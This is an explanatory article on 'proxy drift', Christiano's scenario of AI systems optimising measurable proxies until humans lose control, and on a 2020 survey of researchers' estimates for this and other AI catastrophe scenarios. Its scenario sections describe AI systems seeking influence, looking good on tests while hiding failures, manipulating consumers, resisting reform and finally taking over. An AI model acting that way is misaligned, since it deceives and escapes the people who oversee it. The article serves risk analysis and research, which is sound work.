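# How likely AI safety researchers think a catastrophe from proxy drift alone would be

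## The scenarios researchers were asked to compare

Proxy drift is a hypothetical scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) permanently damages humanity without any AI system trying to gain power. AI systems across society pursue goals that are easy to measure, those measures slowly diverge from what people care about, and by the time this matters, people can no longer change course. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), described the scenario in one part of his two-part online essay *What failure looks like* (2019). The other part, like most well-known stories of AI catastrophe, ends with AI systems in control. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance disagree about which of these scenarios deserves more worry, and an August 2020 survey asked them to estimate how likely each one was.

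### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal. City officials want less crime, but they can't count every crime, so they count the ones in police records. Recorded crime and actual crime usually rise and fall together, but they can diverge when someone's job depends on the recorded number.

That happened in Washington, D.C., after Jerry Wilson became police chief in August 1969 and reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime. Seidman and Couzens (1974) studied the city's figures in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*. The FBI's crime index, which press and politicians followed, counted thefts only if the property was worth $50 or more. Officers decided what the stolen goods were worth without being able to see them. A newspaper reporter found thefts recorded at about $49 for which insurers had sometimes paid the victim several hundred dollars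 more.

The police replied that valuation errors had always existed, so Seidman and Couzens looked for a change in the pattern. Inflation should push a growing share of thefts over the $50 line, and in other large cities it did. In Washington the share rose through 1969 and then fell sharply. The monthly count of large thefts accounted for about 81% of the variation in small ones before Wilson's appointment and about 9% afterwards. The police blamed a bookkeeping change that had brought petty thefts into the central records, but the pattern remained when Seidman and Couzens excluded thefts under $5. They concluded that at least part of the fall in recorded crime came from officers downgrading offences. Some of the fall may have been real, because the city had also enlarged its force from about 3,000 officers to 5,100.

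The same force faced this accusation again half a century later. The Associated Press (2025) reported that a Republican-led House committee and the US attorney's office had each concluded that police made crime look lower than it was. The chief denied any manipulation, and the mayor accused the committee of working to a political timetable. *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026) records that police staff told inspectors that some supervisors had influenced classifications to fit the trends they wanted. The inspectors did not try to establish whether past figures were right.

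A year after Seidman and Couzens published, the British economist Charles Goodhart put the general point in a paper on monetary policy: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. This is Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, brought about by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Their simplest model is

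M = G + noise,

where M is the measured score and G the true value. Anyone who picks the option with the highest M is picking partly for value and partly for luck. Suppose value and noise are independent, bell-shaped and equally variable. An option that scores 2 points above average is then worth, on expectation, 1 point above average, and an option that scores 10 points above is worth 5. The shortfall grows as selection gets harsher, although the high scorer is still a good choice.

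The $49 thefts belong to a worse class of cases, in which people under pressure alter the score without getting any closer to the goal, and more pressure makes them alter it more. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the importance of all these effects depends on how much optimising power goes into the proxy, so they consider the effects especially critical for AI.

### Christiano's two-part story

Christiano assumes throughout that developers have failed to solve "intent alignment", meaning they cannot reliably build systems that try to do what their users want.

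Part 1 starts from the limits of trial and error. A system can use it to get Bob to vote for Alice, by trying many forms of persuasion and keeping whichever works. Trial and error is poorly suited to helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Institutions already favour what they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between measurable goals and others by searching through far more strategies than people could.

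Companies, investors, police forces and legislators hand more and more of their work to such systems. For a time everyone benefits. Then the systems find cheaper ways to raise the measure: profit comes from manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and the public's reported sense of security comes from hiding police failures and suppressing complaints. People notice, improve the proxies and forbid the worst abuses, and for a while this works as well. But the whole arrangement becomes too complex for human reasoning to repair, so the repair work also goes to systems that learn by trial and error against some measurable target. In the end, attempts at large-scale reform meet the combined resistance of "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals." (Whether a system that resists reform is thereby seeking power is disputed.)

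Very little of this has to look like a disaster. People really get richer for a while. Educated people argue in good faith about whether the AI systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks there may be no moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong. He calls the result "going out with a whimper", by which he means that humans lose any real ability to influence where their society is heading.

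In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano argued that people would be unable to take the work back, comparing the AI systems to 100 billion employees. Once people have delegated the world's work to a workforce like that, they have no other way of getting it done, and the workforce is powerful enough to stop them if they try to take it back. A situation that nobody can reverse any longer is called lock-in. The argument depends on people continuing to delegate past the point where they could still manage alone, and in the essay, competition between states and firms keeps them doing so.

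Part 2 concerns what training might produce by accident. Machine learning searches through a huge number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. If one of these policies seeks influence and understands its situation, it will score well, because good performance is how a system comes to be trusted and widely used. Developers can't use its score to distinguish it from a system that simply does its job.

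Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. One worry is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

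Influence-seeking behaviour would then be hard to remove, since any test for good behaviour rewards whatever looks good on the test. Early on, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful by earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Occasionally one fails visibly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears. If engineers are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to serve as a warning.

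In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a bang", society reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from the disorder after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack disables a few systems, the disruption spreads to others, and people are left facing powerful systems they cannot get rid of. Christiano also allows for a quiet version, in which military leaders one day issue an order and nothing happens.

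### The Superintelligence scenario beside them

Christiano argued against an older picture, in which one powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everybody else. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, named this the "Superintelligence" scenario, after Nick Bostrom's book. In their version, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity soon becomes capable of dominating the world, leaving a future with very little of what people value. They later decided the name was a mistake because Bostrom describes many scenarios, though they think this is the one most readers remember.

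Christiano thinks failure will probably not look like the older picture, but he does not rule it out. The faster AI progresses, the closer his expectations come to that picture. He thinks the same two underlying problems would still occur, but inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

| | Proxy drift (Part 1) | Influence-seeking (Part 2) | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI system seek power? | None needs to | Yes, many do | Yes, one does |
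| How sudden is the failure? | Slow, with no clear turning point | Slow build-up, then usually a rapid collapse | Fast |
| Do humans survive? | Probably, with little control | Perhaps not; if they do, with no influence | Left open |

The row on suddenness is a simplification. Kasirzadeh (2024) separates "decisive" AI risks, which are abrupt and overt takeovers, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions interact and gradually push society past critical thresholds. The Superintelligence scenario is plainly decisive, proxy drift looks accumulative, and Part 2 has elements of both. Proxy drift may also be slow only by comparison. In comments under his essay, Christiano wrote that an onlooker might find the whole period quite brief, perhaps on the order of a year, with a takeover by AI systems following soon after.

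He was clearer about survival, arguing that developers could probably build Part 1 systems that avoid killing people, for instance by training them to act in ways that look acceptable to human raters on video. He thought the danger of an AI killing everyone came from systems that have picked up their own goals in training, which is the problem in Part 2. He also regretted that some readers had taken "influence" to mean persuasion. His central examples included control of the military, so losing influence in his sense would be serious.

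### Why a future with living humans can count as a catastrophe

Researchers group proxy drift with human extinction because the term "existential catastrophe" covers more than extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) gives Bostrom's definition of existential risks as those that threaten either to prematurely wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing in a desirable way.

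In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts the possibilities by what becomes locked in: a world without humans, a world in which civilisation has collapsed for good, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation carries on in a terrible form with little or no value. People in that last world might be numerous and well fed, but they would have lost the chance of ever getting to something better. On this view, most of what was at stake lay in that chance, since the future could be very long.

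Proxy drift counts as a catastrophe if the loss is both permanent and very large. A society that gave up some of its influence but could still correct its mistakes would have suffered an ordinary misfortune. Other cases are less clear. At the end of Part 1, for example, human values survive as one force among many, "not even a particularly strong one", and two people who expect this outcome could still disagree about whether most of humanity's potential would be lost.

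### Conditional probabilities, means and medians

An unconditional probability is the chance that something happens at all. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another, and the 2020 survey dealt in these: respondents were to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely each scenario was to be the one responsible. To get from one to the other, multiply:

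P(catastrophe from proxy drift) = P(any AI catastrophe) × P(proxy drift, given an AI catastrophe).

Suppose two hypothetical researchers, Ana and Ben, both give proxy drift a conditional probability of 30%. Ana thinks AI has a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so her unconditional probability for proxy drift is 15%. Ben thinks the chance is 2%, so his is 0.6%. Their survey answers are identical, even though Ana's unconditional probability is 25 times Ben's.

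The conditional probability of a scenario can also change when someone's estimate for that scenario does not. Ana's 50% consists of 15 points for proxy drift and 35 for everything else. If she reads something reassuring about takeover and cuts the 35 to 15, her total falls to 30%, and the conditional probability of proxy drift rises from 30% to 50%, even though she still gives proxy drift 15 points.

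Surveys usually summarize answers with a mean or a median. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and the median is the middle answer when they are sorted. If five people put the probability of a scenario at 0%, 2%, 4%, 14% and 80%, the median is 4% and the mean is 20%, because one person's 80% raises the mean but not the median.

When people divide 100% among several scenarios, the medians also may not add up to 100%. If three people each put 80% on a different one of three scenarios and 10% on each of the other two, every scenario has a median of 10%, and the medians add up to 30%. The means are 33.3% each and do add up to 100%. A scenario can therefore have a low median even if someone in the sample thinks it is by far the most likely.

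## The 2020 survey that asked about proxy drift directly

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to estimate the probabilities of five ways AI might ruin humanity's future, including proxy drift. They published a summary of the answers in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Critics had challenged the original scenarios, described by Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the replacements existed mostly as informal blog posts, so it was no longer clear which scenarios the specialists believed. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wanted to find out, partly to help researchers decide which scenarios deserved more work.

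### Who answered

The organisers invited 135 people and received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%. They wanted people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. Most of the organisations they approached were research institutes and non-profits: AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Mila, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the funder Open Philanthropy and the Partnership on AI. They also invited some independent researchers.

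OpenAI and DeepMind were not among the organisations, although both employed safety researchers at the time. MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, was on the list, but only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked there. More respondents from MIRI might well have raised the figure for the Superintelligence scenario and so lowered the figures for the others.

Everyone invited worked on AI risk or in a closely related area, so as a group they were probably more worried than other AI experts. This greatly affects their estimates of the total risk but has less effect on how they divided it among scenarios, since a person can be very worried about AI without favouring any one scenario. But people also tend to choose a field because of the danger they find most plausible, so a survey with more policy researchers or fewer technical ones could have produced a different split.

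### What respondents had to estimate

The organisers gave respondents a broad definition of an existential catastrophe due to AI, which *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* quotes in the discussion below the summary. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, whether AI caused it directly or contributed enough that it would not have happened otherwise. It also covered a future in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. Proxy drift fits this last case most naturally, so respondents could give it a high probability without imagining extinction.

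One reader noticed that the definition also seemed to cover a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. One of them guessed that most participants had never thought of them.

Respondents then had to assume that such a catastrophe had occurred and divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Three were the Superintelligence scenario and the two parts of *What failure looks like*. The fourth was a war between humans that becomes an existential catastrophe only because of developments in AI, with people deliberately doing the damage. The fifth was misuse, meaning someone intentionally uses AI to cause the catastrophe outside such a war.

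The description of proxy drift had AI systems pursuing "easy-to-measure goals, rather than the goals humans actually care about", until humanity permanently loses some influence over the future. It excluded cases in which the Superintelligence scenario or the influence-seeking scenario also occurs. Because of this exclusion, the answers bear on drift-only catastrophes. A respondent who expected a decade of drifting proxies followed by a seizure of power by influence-seeking systems was supposed to count that future under influence-seeking. (Clarke himself later classed Part 1 as a form of AI takeover, so the exclusion may not have removed power-seeking altogether.)

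Clarke's *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* describes how the team built the questionnaire. They held about ten test calls, each with a volunteer who filled in a draft while thinking aloud. The volunteers were good at finding faults but much worse at fixing them. Several times the team made a change that one volunteer had proposed, and the next volunteer asked for the old version back. In this way the team kept reversing its decision on whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive. Several respondents later complained that the scenarios overlapped. Clarke agreed, and suspected that even respondents who didn't complain had sometimes interpreted the same description differently.

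Respondents chose each probability from a fixed list because the team believed that people reason poorly about very small probabilities when they have to supply their own numbers. The team also asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This was a reasonable way to keep out guesses, but it means the average for each scenario may come from a slightly different set of people.

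### The results

The organisers' summary gives ranges for the medians and means of the named scenarios, but not the values for each scenario. Clarke later published separate means for the three misalignment scenarios, in which the AI systems themselves have the wrong goals, and a combined figure for war and misuse. All the figures in the table are conditional on an AI-caused existential catastrophe.

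| Scenario | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy drift (Part 1) | 10–12.5% | 18% |
| Influence-seeking (Part 2) | 10–12.5% | 16% |
| Superintelligence | 10–12.5% | 16% |
| War | 10–12.5% | 26% together with misuse |
| Misuse | 10–12.5% | 26% together with war |
| Other scenarios | 20% | 25% |

Proxy drift has a slightly higher mean than either of the other misalignment scenarios, but the lead is small enough to be due to chance. Someone with no opinion who spread the probability evenly over the six options would have given each 16.7%. The lead is only about 2 percentage points, and with 75 respondents who disagreed this much, a mean could easily move that far in a new sample of similar people. So the safest reading is that respondents as a group took proxy drift about as seriously as the scenarios in which AI systems seek power.

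That was still a notable result in 2020, because Christiano's version of proxy drift had been circulating for little more than a year, while the Superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than any of the others. Among respondents, 69% said they now gave the Superintelligence scenario a lower probability than in their first year in the field. The organisers warned against reading this as growing doubt about the scenario's premises, because respondents may simply have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first.

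The means are higher than the medians for every option, because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The medians of the three misalignment scenarios add up to between 30% and 37.5%. But when the organisers added up each respondent's three answers, the median total was 50%.

### How far respondents disagreed

The scenarios received similar averages across the 75 respondents, but the respondents did not all think them about equally likely. Individual researchers were opinionated, according to a summary written for the *Alignment Newsletter* that appears in the discussion under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

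Almost all respondents (96%) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, 89% did so for at least two, and 64% for at least three. About half (51%) gave at least two scenarios 5% or less. Yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. These must have been at least five different people, because each respondent's probabilities had to add up to 100%. At least one respondent therefore thought that if AI does ruin the future, there is a 70% or greater chance that proxy drift will be the cause.

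Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also measured the spread by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between a respondent's answer and the mean. It ranged from 9 to 18 percentage points across the six options, and was 13 points for the Superintelligence scenario. They calculated that it would be about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal camps, each putting 100% on its own option and 0% on the rest. The actual spread was therefore a third to two-thirds of the way from perfect agreement to total polarisation.

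The middle half of the answers for the Superintelligence scenario ran from 5% to 20%, a width of 15 points. For another option, the width was 31 points. The summary does not give the corresponding figures for proxy drift.

Respondents had little confidence in their estimates. The organisers asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 6, where 0 meant they had picked their answers at random and 6 meant they were as sure as they would be about the odds of a fair die. The median rating was 2.

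Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked whether respondents' probabilities for the different scenarios were correlated. Clarke checked and found only weak correlations, between some pairs of scenarios. He added that they might have been stronger if respondents had not skipped the scenarios they knew least about. One might expect a correlation because both parts of *What failure looks like* assume that developers fail to solve intent alignment, so a person who thinks alignment is very hard has a reason to give both a high probability.

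Some negative correlation is unavoidable here, because raising one answer means lowering another. If all six options varied equally and nothing else connected them, each pair would have a correlation of −0.2. Weak correlations are about what one would expect if people's views on one scenario were mostly unrelated to their views on the rest. There is little sign of one bloc that believed in misalignment generally and another that believed in human conflict.

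Respondents' concerns differed modestly by line of work. Scott Alexander, who had seen the full paper when most readers had not, reported in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that people in government and policy were somewhat more concerned about war and misuse, while people in technical work were more concerned about a failure to solve "hard optimization problems". He found the graphs hard to read and put the difference at something like 10% against 15%. "Hard optimization problems" could refer to proxy drift in particular or to misalignment in general, so his account does not establish that technical researchers gave proxy drift more credence than policy researchers did.

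The organisers did not preregister the survey, which would have meant writing down in advance which hypotheses they would test and how. Clarke later admitted that he had mostly hoped to find something interesting by staring at the results, and that readers of the team's first attempt had said its conclusions were flawed. Comparisons between groups therefore call for more caution, since anyone who compares enough groups will find a difference somewhere, but simple reports of what people answered are unaffected.

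### Means that do not add up

The published means are inconsistent. In a footnote to their summary, the organisers wrote that each of the five named scenarios had a mean between 15% and 18%. The means for war and misuse should therefore add up to at least 30%, or 29% if both were rounded up, but Clarke later gave their total as 26%.

Trusting the footnote doesn't solve the problem either. If war and misuse each had a mean of 15%, the six means would total 105%, which is impossible if everyone divided 100% among all six options.

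The most likely explanation is the skipped answers, although the organisers have not confirmed this inference. Suppose one respondent gives proxy drift 50% and war 50%, while another skips war because they have never thought about it and gives proxy drift 100%. If the organisers average only the answers they received, proxy drift averages 75% and war 50%, for a total of 125%. A smaller effect of this kind among 75 people could easily produce 105%.

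The 26% may also never have been an average of anything. Clarke gave 49% as the mean for the three misalignment scenarios together, calculated from each respondent's own total, and 25% for "other". Subtract both from 100% and exactly 26% remains. If Clarke got the figure for war and misuse by subtraction, it would absorb whatever discrepancy the skipped answers had caused. (The three separate means sum to 50% instead of 49%, but rounding is enough to account for that.)

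None of this changes the figure for proxy drift by much. The top of the range in the footnote is 18%, so the two accounts agree on this figure. If skipped answers made all the means a little too high, scaling them down to sum to 100% would lower proxy drift from 18% to about 17%.

The full paper would presumably settle the matter, but the organisers did not release it with the summary. They wrote that they might publish it later and offered to share it in the meantime with people who explained why they wanted it. No public version appears to have followed. *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), AI Impacts' list of similar surveys, still used the summary's description nearly two years later. The raw answers are even harder to get, because the organisers had promised respondents that only the three organisers would see the data. Clarke later regretted that promise, when they could have used help with the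 analysis.

### What respondents meant by "other"

The most popular option was "other scenarios", which had no description and received a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. Some respondents wrote comments explaining what they had in mind. The organisers noted that most of these scenarios had no public write-up.

Martin had access to all of the comments and used them in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* to catalogue catastrophes that do not involve a takeover by hostile AI. Some respondents worried that critical infrastructure would become fragile once AI runs it, so that a failure in one system spreads to others or society gets stuck with a dangerous way of developing the technology. Others described a gradual erosion of values, institutions and human abilities. Respondents also mentioned AI systems that run things without human oversight, much as a bureaucracy might, and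 systems that optimise the goals people gave them and look aligned but cause harm nobody anticipated.

That last idea is very close to proxy drift. The comments about erosion and unsupervised control are fairly close too, since Christiano's story also ends with institutions that people no longer understand or steer. Clarke, who had also read the comments, noted that at least a few respondents had explicitly described variations on one of the three misalignment scenarios. He concluded that those scenarios and their variants accounted for between 50% and 75% of the total probability, probably closer to 50%.

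So 18% may understate how much credence respondents gave to proxy drift in a broad sense. Nobody has published a count of the comments, and the size of any understatement is unknown. If a fifth of the probability under "other" belonged with proxy drift, for example, its mean would rise from 18% to 23%. That would put it well ahead of the other named scenarios but far short of a majority.

Some respondents who chose "other" may also have expected AI to wear down institutions without thinking that easily measured goals are the cause. Martin put many of the slow scenarios in a category called "Decay" and, as a first impression, rated them as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, because they had no obvious path to an existential catastrophe. Similarly, a researcher can think it very likely that AI systems will pursue bad proxies and still give proxy drift a low number in a survey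 like this, because they expect society to cope or eventually recover.

### From a share of the risk to a probability

How much of the worry about misaligned AI is worry about proxy drift? The means of the three misalignment scenarios were 18%, 16% and 16%, which total 50%. Proxy drift's part of that is

18 / 50 = 36%.

An even split among the three scenarios would give each 33%. The published range for the medians allows any share from about 29% to 38%, so the medians can't show whether proxy drift got more or less than an even share. On either measure, respondents gave roughly a third of their credence in misalignment catastrophes to this scenario, which doesn't require any system to seek power, and about two-thirds to the two scenarios in which systems do.

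Getting from there to an unconditional probability requires an estimate of the total risk. The summary does not contain one, and AI Impacts accordingly describes the survey as an attempt to find the most likely scenarios rather than to estimate the probability of the risks. But the organisers did ask respondents for estimates, and Alexander reported the results. The median respondent put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at about 10% (mean 23%), with answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%. The median for the next 50 years was about 5% (mean 12%). For a world in which the communities most concerned about AI risk did no further work on safety and governance, it was about 25% (mean 32%).

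Alexander summed up the 10% as the chance that unaligned AI will cause human extinction, but the figure also includes wars, misuse and futures in which everyone survives. This broader scope makes the figure easier to use for estimating the risk from proxy drift, because the total and the conditional answers then refer to the same set of catastrophes.

Multiplying the median total by the mean share gives

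10% × 18% = 1.8%,

and using the median share of 10% to 12.5% gives 1% to 1.25%. So the survey suggests an unconditional probability of roughly 1 to 2% for a catastrophe from proxy drift alone. If one uses the mean for the total risk as well, the answer is 23% × 18%, or about 4%. The choice between 2% and 4% is largely a choice about how much influence the most alarmed respondents should have.

All of these are rough guides, because the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. The researchers Ana and Ben put the total risk at 50% and 2%. Suppose Ana gives proxy drift a conditional probability of 10% and Ben gives it 50%. Their average total risk is 26% and their average conditional probability is 30%, and multiplying these gives 7.8%. But Ana's own probability for proxy drift is 5% and Ben's is 1%, so the true average is 3%. If they swap conditional probabilities,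 the two averages and their product stay the same, but Ana's probability for proxy drift becomes 25% and Ben's 0.2%, so the true average rises to 12.6%.

The same thing could have happened in the survey. If the respondents who were most worried about AI mainly feared a hostile superintelligence, the average probability for proxy drift would be lower than the multiplication gives. If they mainly feared proxy drift, it would be higher. The organisers could work out the right figure by multiplying each respondent's two answers before averaging, but they have not published it, and nobody else has the data. Even that figure would not show the very large differences between respondents, whose estimates of the total risk ranged widely.

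In 2023 Maxime Riche matched each of the survey's scenarios to a field of work that might prevent it. He concluded that, taking the results at face value, research on cooperation and research on the hardest alignment problems differed in importance by no more than a factor of two. In the comments under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke doubted that the results could support this, because the respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work could reduce several risks at once. Better cooperation, for example, might reduce the risks of both war and misalignment. Riche agreed that a more precise model would help but didn't think the uncertainty was a reason to set the survey aside unless more reliable information existed elsewhere.

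## How the wording and the list of options shaped the answers

Respondents to the 2020 survey gave proxy drift about the same average probability as each of the two scenarios in which AI systems seek power. But the organisers described the three scenarios differently, setting a lower bar for proxy drift in one respect and a higher bar in another. They also listed it among six options, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's estimate of how likely an event is depends on what else is on the list.

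This table condenses the descriptions in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. The sixth option, "other scenarios", had no description.

| Option | What happens | What humanity loses | What does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy drift | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure | "some influence over the future", permanently | Cases where influence-seeking or the Superintelligence scenario also occurs |
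| Influence-seeking | Training accidentally produces several AI systems that seek influence and later fail catastrophically | Its existence, or "all influence over the future", permanently | No exclusions |
| Superintelligence | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Nearly everything "we value" in the future | No exclusions |
| War | People deliberately do the damage in a war that AI has made worse | Unspecified, but enough for an existential catastrophe | No exclusions |
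| Misuse | Someone intentionally misuses AI | Unspecified, but enough for an existential catastrophe | Misuse in a war that developments in AI brought about |

### "Some" influence or "all" of it

The influence-seeking scenario required humans to die out or lose all their influence, whereas losing some influence was enough for proxy drift. The proxy drift condition looks easier to meet, so this difference should have raised its figure.

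How much the wording affected the answers depends on how respondents combined the description with the definition of an existential catastrophe. If people survived, the definition required a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A careful respondent would therefore have counted a loss of influence only if it was drastic, but a hastier one could have counted any permanent loss of influence.

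Suppose a researcher considers 100 possible futures. In 10 of them, AI systems seize power. In 5, proxies drift until humans have lost almost all their influence, and in another 15, the drift leaves humans with permanently about a fifth less influence. If only drastic losses count as catastrophes, there are 15 catastrophes and proxy drift causes 5 of them, or 33%. If the researcher expects the same futures but counts any permanent loss, there are 30 catastrophes and proxy drift causes 20 of them, or 67%.

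The word "some" could also have lowered the figure, because it usually suggests "not all", whereas Christiano's story ends with humans losing any real ability to steer their society. A respondent who expected drift to go that far might have thought the description too mild and put the probability under "other". This was probably less common, because the questionnaire identified the scenario as Part 1 of *What failure looks like*, and people who knew the essay may have answered with it in mind and hardly noticed "some".

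No data show whether the wording or the list of options shaped the answers, since the organisers describe only one version of the questionnaire. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that group tested for such effects in later surveys of AI researchers at large by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings of a question and comparing the answers. With 75 respondents split into groups of 37 and 38, the same test would have reliably detected only differences of about 10 percentage points or more, if answers about proxy drift varied as much as those about the Superintelligence scenario.

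### Drift followed by a takeover

The exclusion in the description of proxy drift pushed the figure down, because neither of the other two misalignment scenarios had a matching one.

This can make a large difference. Imagine a researcher who thinks about AI-caused catastrophes as follows:

- 40%: proxies drift for years, and then influence-seeking systems seize power
- 10%: proxies drift and no system ever seizes power
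- 20%: AI systems seize power without any drift beforehand
- 30%: war, misuse or something else

This researcher thinks proxy drift plays a part in half of all AI catastrophes, but the correct answer on the questionnaire is 10%. Christiano may have been in a similar position, since he commented that a takeover might follow soon after the period of drift. A respondent who agreed with him about that would have had to put much of the probability for his Part 1 story under Part 2.

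The exclusion helps in estimating the risk from proxy drift alone. It misleads only people who take the 18% to be the share of catastrophes in which bad proxies matter at all. That share must be at least as high, and could be much higher. But the exclusion appeared in brackets at the end of the description, and nobody knows how many respondents applied it. Anyone who overlooked it would have given proxy drift too large a share.

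The final questionnaire was a compromise between testers who wanted mutually exclusive scenarios and testers who did not. It separated proxy drift from the other two misalignment scenarios, and misuse from war, but allowed other overlaps. Suppose two states rely on AI advisers that optimise a poor measure of national security, and their leaders deliberately start a ruinous war on that advice. Respondents could reasonably count this as war, because people did the damage on purpose, or as proxy drift, because the bad measure led them to do it. Such overlaps could move the figure either way.

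### Catastrophes from too little AI

The organisers defined an AI catastrophe so broadly that it included harm from too little AI, such as a nuclear war that a well-aligned system would have prevented.

Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher who had taken the survey, recalled being unsure whether to include such cases. Another commenter objected more strongly that the organisers had combined the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little, although the first might be a reason to stop AI research and the second a reason to fund it. An organiser replied that in both cases different decisions about AI would have avoided the catastrophe, and that the survey was about what might go wrong, not what to do.

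Schuett, an organiser of the survey, guessed in his reply below *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that most participants had never thought of such cases, and said these cases had probably not distorted the results meaningfully. But he conceded that Filan's comment showed the issue was "not irrelevant".

Any distortion would have lowered the figure for proxy drift. A war whose only connection to AI was that AI failed to prevent it doesn't fit the war option, which required developments in AI to have contributed. Respondents could only put such a war under "other", which left fewer points for the named scenarios. If such cases received a tenth of all the probability, proxy drift's share of the remaining catastrophes would be 18% / 0.9 = 20%. Going by Schuett's guess, the correction would be smaller.

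In another way the breadth of the definition helped proxy drift, which would presumably have done much worse in a survey about extinction alone.

### The one-hour rule

Respondents were supposed to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. In his retrospective on the survey, Clarke warned against setting the bar for expertise too high, because people who have thought more about a risk scenario are likely to take it more seriously. A scenario's average therefore leaves out people who avoided it because it seemed silly to them.

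This would have raised the means of all the named scenarios, perhaps especially that of proxy drift, since more people had probably spent an hour on the older Superintelligence scenario. For example, if 60 of the 75 respondents gave proxy drift a mean of 18%, and the 15 who skipped it would have given it 8%, the mean for all 75 would have been 16%. The organisers have not published how many people skipped each scenario, so the size of the effect is unknown.

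### What people forget when it is not on the list

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the same three researchers published in 1978 on how people respond to an incomplete list. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. Six main branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism, and a seventh covered "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures to start belonged to each branch.

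Two other groups of students saw the tree without three of its six main branches. The instructions warned that the branches shown probably did not cover every possibility. Anyone who took this into account should have moved the missing branches' entire share to "all other problems". The researchers repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

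| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "All other", full tree | "All other", shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only about 16% of the missing share to the catch-all category in one version and 28% in the other. Most of the rest went to the remaining named branches. For instance, the share of failures they attributed to the battery rose from 26% to 43% when the starting system, ignition and mischief were removed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

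Slovic and colleagues judged the mechanics to be almost as insensitive as the students. The mechanics did move about 41% of the missing share, noticeably better than the students, though only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of experts and laypeople, supports the more favourable view of expertise. People who knew more about the subject still did not fully adjust for what was missing, but they were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less.

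In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) ran an experiment comparing three possible reasons for these underestimates. People might fail to think of causes the tree does not show, be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. They found that the main problem was failing to think of the causes. Unclear categories made the underestimates worse, and trust in the tree did not explain them.

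This suggests that respondents in 2020 gave too much probability to the named scenarios and too little to "other scenarios", even though "other" had the highest average of the six. Suppose that scenarios missing from the list should have received 30% in total, and that AI researchers were as good as the mechanics at allowing for them. About 12 points would have gone to "other", and 18 would have stayed with the five named scenarios. If those 18 points were distributed in proportion to the published means, roughly 4 went to proxy drift, and a complete list would have reduced proxy drift's mean from 18% to about 14%.

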